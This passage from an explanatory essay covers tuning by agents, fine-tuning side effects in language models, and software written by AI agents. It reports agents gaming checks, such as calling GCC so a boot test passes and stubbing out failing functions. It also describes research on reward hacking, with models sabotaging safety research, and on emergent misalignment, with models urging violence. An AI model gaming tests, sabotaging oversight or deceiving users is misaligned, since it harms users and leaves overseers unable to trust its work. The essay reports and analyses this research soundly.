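The rewriting agent and TPE effectively tied, since the difference between them is much smaller than the variation between repeats. When the agent could change only the 14 settings, it did worse than chance because its search was too narrow. Other language-model methods failed for a different reason. Many combinations of settings crash because the computer runs out of memory, and two of these methods crashed in 48 and 61 per cent of their trials, about as often as random choice, even though they could read the full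 history. TPE crashed in 11 per cent. Classical methods keep an estimate of which regions work, in effect a small performance map, and update it after every trial. In the hybrid, a classical method kept that estimate and the language model could override its suggestions in 30 per cent of trials.

Karpathy's agent, by contrast, produced an improved script and a list of the edits it tried. It tested each edit on the script as it stood at the time, so the list does not show which of the 20 improvements depend on one another. An engineer who wanted to remove one would have to measure the effect with a new run, which takes only five minutes.

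Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents run about 10,000 experiments on a similar contest. The agents were very good at sweeping settings and combining known methods, but had trouble coming up with new ideas and needed human results to keep improving. An agent could spend hours going over the same few settings. Later models may well do better. But measuring how settings affect results mostly takes many repetitive experiments, which agents can already run.

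### Alchemy and engineering

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in a prize acceptance speech at the main machine-learning conference that the field had become alchemy. He said that alchemists had produced useful metallurgy, dyes and glass, along with worthless cures. He was content with such methods for sharing photographs, but not for systems used in health care or public debate. One of his examples was a team whose error rate jumped from under 25 per cent to almost 100 after colleagues changed how the software rounded numbers, a factor that a chart of learning rates would not have included.

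Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. Engineers had almost always built working devices before anyone had the theory, he replied, and he gave five examples. He added that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade because they preferred methods they could analyse. His examples need some sorting:

| Device | Theory that came later, according to LeCun | What its makers already had |
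|---|---|---|
| Telescope (1608) | Optics | Craft knowledge of lenses; Kepler worked out a better design by 1611 |
| Steam engine (1712) | Thermodynamics | The discovery that air has weight and can push a piston |
| Aeroplane (1903) | Aerodynamics | A formula for lift, with a wrong constant |
| Radio (1890s) | Information theory | Maxwell's equations, from the 1860s |
| Electronic computer (1940s) | Computer science | Turing's theory of computation, from 1936 |

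The steam engine supports LeCun best, since Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. The aeroplane supports him too. The Wright brothers used their own glider trials to correct the wrong constant, which bore Smeaton's name because engineers had traced it to his 1759 paper, and then tested some 200 small wings in a wind tunnel. Radio is a poor example. Information theory came later, but Heinrich Hertz had looked for radio waves because Maxwell's theory predicted them. The ammonia process also began with theory, when Haber calculated the highest possible yield. LeCun's claim holds fairly well if it means that devices usually precede a theory good enough to calculate their performance, but it is wrong about as often as it is right if it means that they precede any relevant theory.

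Even the stronger version would not have answered Rahimi's worry about what happens in the meantime. Bosch's first converters burst while his chemists were making excellent progress with the catalyst. Rahimi also complained that researchers repeated untested explanations, and he was soon proved right. His example was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. Santurkar and colleagues, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), deliberately made the distribution unstable and found that the technique still helped almost as much.

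Theorists have since made some progress on why scaling laws exist. Sharma and Kaplan, in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), treat a network as something that interpolates between known points. Suppose the data really vary in $d$ independent ways. If the network can divide that space into $N$ regions, each region has a width of about $N^{-1/d}$. A straight-line approximation within a region has an error proportional to the width squared, and the loss goes as the square of the error, so

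$$L - E \propto N^{-4/d}$$

This is a power law, like those found in the sweeps. It also explains why the returns are so slow, since halving the width of every region requires $2^d$ times as many regions. The theory performed well on small artificial problems where the researchers knew $d$. For language, nobody has a confident independent estimate of $d$, and the values inferred from the fits disagree. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, while the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's group fitted in 2020, without a separate term for $E$, implies about 53. Li and colleagues leave deriving the Step Law from first principles to future work, so developers still get their exponents by training models.

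## Side effects of fine-tuning language models

Few organisations train a large language model from scratch. Most *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, often only a few thousand. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, call this standard practice for adapting a model to a particular job. Scaling laws can't predict how a few thousand new examples will change a model's answers on other subjects, because they predict only its average loss.

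Developers often check a fine-tuned model by running the same benchmarks before and after. This gives them a small performance map, which can look reassuring even when the model's behaviour has changed a great deal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models with downloadable weights on 13 sets of examples chosen to cause trouble. They tested capability with science questions, arithmetic problems and instructions to follow. They also used 3,202 prompts to test for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning. If $r$ is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and $r'$ the share afterwards, their measure of the change is

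$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer is now bad. For Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the 13 sets, capability fell by only 1.7 percentage points while $\Delta$ was 0.31. A developer who ran only the capability tests would probably have approved the change. The bad behaviour would have been an *unmeasured outcome*, an effect of a change that the tests did not record, as Smeaton's trials did not record the strain on a mill.

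### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known side effect of fine-tuning in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's group called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

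Betley's group found that about 20 per cent of the answers to eight test questions were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the group had picked those eight because they produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the problem occurs.

Betley's group also built two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, and it did not seem to cause broad misalignment either. The flawed code was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which also depended on the request. A developer who recorded only the answers used in training would have missed this parameter.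 The group suggested that inserting insecure code without telling the user implies bad intentions, whereas supplying it on request does not.

### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that the second control set can cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions in their usual form. When the questions included a few words about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, as the training requests had, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent.

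Other researchers had proposed diluting bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
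| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

This is an interaction between the training data and the form of the prompt, and a tester who used only ordinary prompts would miss almost all of it. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, cutting the rate under the code-like prompt to 0.41 per cent, compared with zero for the original model.

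Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, came across another omitted parameter, the length of the answers in the training data. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to realign it so thoroughly that further training on risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the group made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

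### Which models show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. The two models that showed it consistently both have more than 200 billion weights, which suggests that larger models are more susceptible.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, and they found large changes in much smaller models. The disagreement may come mostly from the training data, since their 13 datasets included bad advice and false statements as well as code. With insecure code alone, their eight models, none larger than 70 billion weights, had an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions, which agrees well with Schreiber and Goldstein's results. But the insecure code also produced a $\Delta$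 of 0.18 for discrimination, a change that the standard test for this side effect did not measure.

The two newest models in the comparison changed least. Gemma-4-31B had an average $\Delta$ of 0.079, and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. Newer models may be harder to misalign, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two models, and Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and data only once. The Qwen result may also reflect the fine-tuning method. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In Qwen, the adapter changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of the 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect.

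Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Stopping early is therefore an easy remedy, found by varying the length of training. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of the default also removed about three-quarters of the misalignment while keeping nearly all the task performance.

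Stopping training early didn't work as well for models trained on reckless medical advice, which misaligned all 12 of them early in training. Some test questions also concerned safety and harm, so the side effect was hard to separate from the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

### A preference passed on through numbers

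In the cases so far, a careful reader could have spotted something wrong in the training examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025; also published in *Nature*, 2026) found a side effect they called *subliminal learning*, which reading the data would not reveal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the experimenter tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asks it to name its favourite animal. The student answers "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

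Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and they offered a theoretical reason. A simplified version starts with two identical models and moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, even a list of numbers, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

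$$\delta^{\mathsf T}\left(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

so the student can't move against the teacher's change, and normally moves partly along it. If the student starts from different weights, this argument no longer applies. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas in the cat experiment the trait came from an instruction, so it explains that case only loosely.

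Later experiments mostly support the view that a shared starting point matters, although it is not strictly necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students, one Qwen and one Llama, trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few per cent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared many small Pythia students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The student beat every control in 97 per cent of runs when it shared the teacher's base model, but in only 19 per cent when both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed. In those successful runs, the median gain was 35 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

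The effect can involve skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on the same model, Qwen3.6-35B, became better at counting letters after training on those answers, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as its control.

A description of the data alone thus omits a parameter, the starting model. "Ten thousand lists of numbers" does not specify which model generated them, just as the bits of Thompson's evolved circuit did not specify the patch of silicon. A developer who fine-tunes on another model's output would do well to record which model produced it.

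The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student named wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13 per cent when it was empty. The size of the adapter made a large difference too, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion was probably too strong, since Tang and colleagues got the effect by training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

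### Changing the instruction during training

Betley's second control set suggested a remedy, which was to keep the training answers but change the instruction before them. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that exits before any of its tests run. In their experiments, models that learned such tricks on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious actors.

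MacDiarmid's group then added an instruction during training that presented reward hacking as acceptable, a technique researchers call *inoculation prompting*. The models still hacked, but they did not become broadly misaligned. This result supports the view that what a model learns from cheating depends on whether the cheating breaks a rule.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Across five runs without the changed instruction, the models' misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. With it, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

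Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking much more favourably, but after it had learned to hack, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than with no remedy. Because the instruction had worked, it was plausible that the documents would too, and only a separate experiment showed that they didn't.

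The original result has been harder to reproduce in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied OLMo and GPT-OSS models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models reliably learned to hack when their prompts described the tricks, but even the most misaligned of these averaged only about 4 to 6 per cent misalignment across six tests. Inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit, though Golechha and colleagues agreed that this result was hard to interpret because there was so little misalignment to prevent.

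Inoculation can also turn the training instruction into a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the falsehoods. When they restored that instruction during testing, 21.6 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Anthropic's training is closer to the second case, so inoculation may work better there than in many laboratory tests. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic warned that effective instructions may be difficult to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened their effect. Developers therefore have to find a good instruction largely by trial.

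### What internal analysis could predict

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the mechanism behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that had risen most after fine-tuning on bad examples and strengthened them one at a time in the original model. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

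Wang and colleagues proposed that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on insecure code can strengthen a malicious character, because such a character would write that code. The same character then gives bad answers on other subjects. This proposal would also explain the result from Betley's second control set, since a helpful teacher could write the same flawed code for a class.

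The feature had some predictive value. Its activation rose clearly when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared on the usual test only when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on 5 per cent insecure code did misbehave under code-like prompts. The two groups diluted the code with different material, but the feature may well have reflected a real change that ordinary questions did not reveal. It was also more active in a reward-hacking model that scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive in others.

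Later work supports parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar changes in other models. Features for sarcasm and manipulation rose and those for refusal and empathy fell, although most of the features that changed had no obvious link to alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified the relevant internal pattern before misaligning any model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. However, Rao and colleagues found that sudden turns in the adapter's weights, which earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

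A similar dispute concerns subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that researchers can predict which traits will pass to a student model by first trying to induce each trait through the student's internal activity. Tang and colleagues found the same association, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher showed the trait, which is easier to measure.

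All these predictions concern side effects that researchers had already seen in models' answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they knew which misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it. When they instead compared activity on the training examples alone, the toxic persona feature still ranked among the 100 features whose activity rose most. They did not know how well they could have identified which of the 100 caused harm.

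## Changing software written by AI agents

Software engineers usually have many more test questions than Wang and colleagues did. They keep these questions in a *test suite*, a collection of short programs that each give the software an input and check the output. By 2026, AI agents, models that can run commands and edit files for long periods without help, were writing programs of 100,000 lines or more. The test suite is the main record of how a program behaves when nobody has read its code closely.

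Close reading also seems to be getting rarer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks the comments that human reviewers leave on proposed changes to software. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on changes that used AI as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on changes without AI. Part of the fall may reflect longer changes, but each line still got less attention.

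### Tests as a performance map

A test suite shows which output goes with which input, but not why. The inputs are operating conditions, like the air speed in Durand's wind tunnel. A designer could interpolate between two of Durand's measurements because the curve between them was smooth. But a program branches on exact comparisons, so a single extra byte of input can make it run code that no test has ever run.

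No one can measure every point, either. A function that takes one 64-bit number has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. How much confidence a smaller number of tests can give is a statistical question.

A test suite also covers only one design, because its results apply strictly to the version of the program that ran. Durand's 48 models, by contrast, let a designer compare pitch ratios. Once an agent edits a line, an engineer has to run the tests again. This takes much less effort than repeating a road test, and a software team can often rerun its whole suite after every change.

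### A C compiler in two weeks

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agents worked almost entirely by themselves and had no internet access. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard suites for C compilers.

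Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, since agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests allow it. One gap remained on ordinary PC processors, where Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. The kernel allows 32 kilobytes for this code, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60. The agents had their compiler call GCC, the standard free C compiler, for that piece, so a test that only checked whether Linux started would have passed.

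Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with a system that reran the tests on each change and enforced the results more strictly. But when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and fixes still often broke things that had worked, and he concluded that the program was close to the limit of what the model could handle. He gives no count of the breakages, so it is hard to say how bad the problem was. A system like his can stop only the faults that a test detects.

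Carlini also put GCC to a more legitimate use, locating faults in the new compiler. All 16 agents kept running into the same fault when they compiled Linux, and they overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and gave only the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel then worked, those remaining files had not triggered the fault. If it failed, an agent could hand more files back to GCC until it found the one that did.

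Even after every file worked separately, some pairs of files failed together. This is an interaction, and a build with 2,000 files has almost 2 million pairs to check.

Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, later reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). He thought that automating coding makes design and stewardship more important. Carlini himself called the code reasonable but nowhere near as good as what an expert Rust programmer might write.

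### Translating Bun

Carlini's agents had to come up with a design, but Jarred Sumner gave his agents one to copy. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Forgetting to release memory causes leaks, and releasing it twice can cause crashes. Rust's compiler prevents many of these mistakes, so Sumner had agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, which gives Sumner an interest in a good result, though users can run the program and check many of his claims.

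The translation took 11 days in May and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices, with up to 64 Claude agents running at once. One agent translated a file, and two others that saw only the result looked for reasons it was wrong. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on both versions. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made 1.39 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on every platform, after checking that the tests were really running.

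The agents took shortcuts here as well. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty ones. A failed test also did not always mean a fault. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and was meant to produce an error, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully. A person had to decide whether this change was good.

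By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all of which his team had fixed. Several affected one case and left a very similar one alone:

| Feature | Still worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text stored in two-byte units | Even number of bytes | Odd number of bytes: Bun crashed |
| Storing long file names | Up to 270,272 names | More names: Bun crashed |
| Reloading some edited web pages | Debug version of Bun | Release version of Bun |

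In the first case, the Zig code had ignored a leftover byte, but the Rust function that replaced it stopped the program. In the third, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same. The version tested was an omitted parameter, since anyone who ran only the debug version would have missed the difference.

An agent caused the file-name fault by entering 64 where the original Zig code used 2,048. The original allowed for 8.4 million names, and large projects hit the reduced limit. Rust's safety checks stopped the program from writing outside its memory, but they could not supply the right number. A comment beside the 64 called it a placeholder, so a careful reader would have found the fault without running the code.

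Sumner had asked for a literal translation partly so that people could still read the result. Engineers who knew the Zig version could find the same parts in the Rust version, so his team kept much of its knowledge of how the software worked. Nobody had that kind of knowledge about Carlini's compiler.

### After the release

Bun's new version was in use well before its official release. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had run on it since 17 June, and Willison found the unreleased version number in his own copy. Prisma, a database company, tested the new version on problems it had met with the old one. In the old version, the pool of database connections stopped working when a machine paused and resumed, but the Rust version recovered. Some memory leaks were also gone. Building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 megabytes of memory in the old version and 609 in the new one.

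The official release, Bun 1.4, came on 20 August, about six weeks after the date Sumner had first announced. Bun (2026) listed over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3 and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the older program Bun is meant to replace. In early September, Bun fixed another 202 issues in version 1.4.1 and labelled at least 15 of them regressions in 1.4.0, meaning faults in things that had worked before. For example, web requests with a time limit of 4 seconds or less timed out too early. The notes don't separate faults in the translation from faults in the many other changes, which included rewriting some modules.

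A day later the Bun team had to fix two regressions that version 1.4.1 had introduced. One made Bun's bundler, which combines source files, give two variables the same name. Programs that used the Elysia web framework then failed to load, and in some other programs the same fault could produce wrong values with no error message. The team added a test for the fault only after users had found it.

Shortly before the release, Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained about broken promises and a lack of human control. The project had more than 5,000 open proposals for changes, and in one month a bot had made 15,800 commits while Sumner made 790. It is reasonable to worry about whether anyone understands the program, but this isn't evidence that it works badly. By the end of October, Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reported that Trigger.dev, a company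 that runs background tasks for other firms, offered an option in which customers' code and its own both ran on Bun 1.4.4. The rewrite seems to have been good enough for serious use. Without a count for earlier versions, we can't tell whether it caused more regressions than a normal release of that size.

Sumner's team has since looked for faults that its list of tests does not cover. It ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 fixes. In October the team released a Rust translation of Microsoft's TypeScript checker, a tool that finds certain errors in code before it runs. The translation passed all 51,210 official tests, but Sumner (2026) said in *Bun v1.4.3* that this was not enough for such a complex program. The team deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects and compared every error message with those from Microsoft's checker.

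This is the same idea as Carlini's use of GCC. An existing program can supply the expected output for any input engineers think of, so they can extend the map with little effort. The old program can't do this for features it lacks, and the translation will inherit any fault that the comparison treats as correct.

### Breaking things over many revisions

Most benchmarks for coding agents would not have revealed the problem that Carlini described. *TDAD* (2026) points out that they mainly rank agents by how many tasks they solve. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, also tests whether features that worked before still work, but its leaderboard does not show the results.

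*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built from 100 pairs of versions from the histories of 68 real Python projects. The two versions in a pair are, on average, 71 commits and 233 days of development apart. An agent starts with the earlier version and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the later version's tests. In each round, one copy of the model studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another edits the code to meet them.

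Let $n_0$ be the number of tests that pass at the start, $n_*$ the number that pass in the real later version, and $n$ the number that pass now. The score for a round is

$$a = \begin{cases}\dfrac{n-n_0}{n_*-n_0} & \text{if } n\ge n_0\\[2ex] \dfrac{n-n_0}{n_0} & \text{if } n<n_0\end{cases}$$

If 80 tests pass at the start and 100 is the target, an agent with 90 passing tests scores 0.5, and one with 60 scores −0.25. The overall score is a weighted average over the rounds, and the researchers can give later rounds more weight to reward code that stays easy to change.

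This score can hide broken tests, because an agent that repairs 15 tests and breaks 5 gets the same 0.5 as one that repairs 10 and breaks none. Chen and colleagues therefore also reported the share of tasks in which an agent never broke a passing test. For most of the 20 models, this share was below 0.25, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5.

These figures cover whole tasks, and an agent can look quite reliable in a single round yet still be very likely to cause damage over a long series. If every task lasted 20 rounds and the risk were the same in each, a model with a share of 0.25 would break something in about 7 per cent of rounds, since $0.933^{20}\approx0.25$, and a model with a share of 0.5 would do so in about 3.4 per cent.

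Chen and colleagues published these results in March 2026, and later models probably break less, since newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same company. The projects began with code from real repositories, much of it presumably written by people, and agents might do better or worse on programs that agents wrote from the start. On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models followed style rules better than the human developers had, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that takes account of how many branches the code has. This suggests that programs written by agents may be harder to change, though the index is only a rough guide to that.

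### What a revert rate detects

Companies can't benchmark how their software will fare in the future, so they often track how many changes they have to undo. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, the tenth month, and by then AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes. The share of changes that the company later reverted stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes.

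That is good news as far as it goes. If AI had caused a wave of obvious failures, one of the two measures would very likely have risen. But before a revert can happen, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and prefer undoing the change to repairing it. So the share of reverted changes is roughly

$$r = f \times d \times u$$

where $f$ is the share of changes with a fault, $d$ the chance that someone notices and traces it, and $u$ the chance that they undo the change. Suppose faults rose from 4 to 6 per cent of changes, while the chance of noticing one fell from three-quarters to a half. The revert rate would not move.

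There is some reason to worry about $d$. The share of changes reviewed by people fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Each human reviewer handled about twice as many changes and increasingly approved them without comment. The automated reviewers may have caught as much as people used to, but the revert rate can't show whether they did.

The revert rate also misses faults that engineers repair in place. Sumner's team fixed the known regressions in Bun and kept the rewrite, so a count of reverts could have been zero. The rate of follow-up fixes includes some of these repairs, but only for faults that someone has found. Neither figure would show a security hole that no attacker has used yet, or a program that gets a little harder to change each month. Most of the gain in output came in newer parts of the company's code, with hardly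 any in the oldest, so the flat revert rate may be weak evidence of how safely AI can alter an old program that few people remember.

### A rule short enough to read

AI can also write code that people can easily read. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose edits to a program and an automatic test scores each version. This is a search like Thompson's, except that each candidate is ordinary source code. DeepMind used it to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where a machine may run out of memory while some of its processors are idle.

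Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The rule picks the machine with the highest value of

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The two ratios add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so machines tend to score higher when the job would use similar shares of their free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. A machine with 10 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −2.4, and one with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. On the second, it would have left 72 gigabytes free but only 2 processors.

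DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google chose the rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and because engineers could interpret it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily.

These benefits matter most when someone wants to change the rule. An engineer can see without testing that a job requesting no memory would make the rule divide by zero. An engineer adding a third resource, such as disk space, would know which imbalance the new terms should penalise. They couldn't learn either of these things from a table of scores. But the rule fits in a few lines, and nobody can read a 100,000-line compiler in the same way.

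### Proving a property for every input

Engineers can sometimes replace the tests with a proof. They write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI model writes a proof that the program meets it. A separate program checks each step of the proof. For a program that takes a 64-bit input, the proof covers all $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible values.

C compilers offer a good comparison. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs and compared how different compilers handled them. They found more than 325 previously unknown faults, some of them in GCC. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong output from the proved part of CompCert, though they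 did find faults in the unproved parts.

A proof also suits programs that change often. After an edit, the old proof may no longer work, and someone has to repair it. If the checker accepts the new proof, the property still holds for every input, and nobody has to guess which old features the edit might have broken. This is true even if the code is as hard to understand as the tiled metal on a wireless chip. Repairing proofs used to take experts a lot of time, but AI models are reducing the effort required.

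People still have to understand the specification. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program return its items in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. For a compiler, engineers can write down what the source language means and what the processor does, although this is a lot of work. Bun would be much harder to specify, because a large part of what it must do is behave like Node.js, and nobody has a complete formal description of that behavior.

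Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 faults in three systems that came with proofs. The faults were in the specifications, in the tools that checked the proofs, and in assumptions about the surrounding unproved software. Specifications also omit some effects on purpose. CompCert's proof, for example, does not cover speed, so an edit that halved the speed of every compiled program could still pass the checker.

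## When performance maps are enough to change a system safely

Few AI-built systems come with a proof like CompCert's, so an engineer who wants to change one usually has to rely on a performance map. Such maps worked much better in some of the cases so far than in others.

| Case | Varied | Held fixed | Measured | Response | Similarity law or checking theory | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
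| Water wheel | Load, flow, head, floats | Close channel | Work, speed | Smooth | Law of falling bodies; later, full-sized mills | Nothing on record, but the trials left out strain |
| Propellers | Blade shape, $V/ND$ | Blade material, low tip speed | Thrust, torque | Smooth | $V/ND$ | Efficiency at high tip speeds |
| Ammonia catalyst | Additives, poisons, temperature, pressure | Basic reactor design | Yield, lifetime | Very sensitive to traces of poison | Same material at any scale; equilibrium theory | Steel converters burst |
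| Test roads | Layer thickness, axle load | Soil, climate, materials | Serviceability | Smooth but steep | Theory of elasticity, used later | Life predictions, some over 100 times too high |
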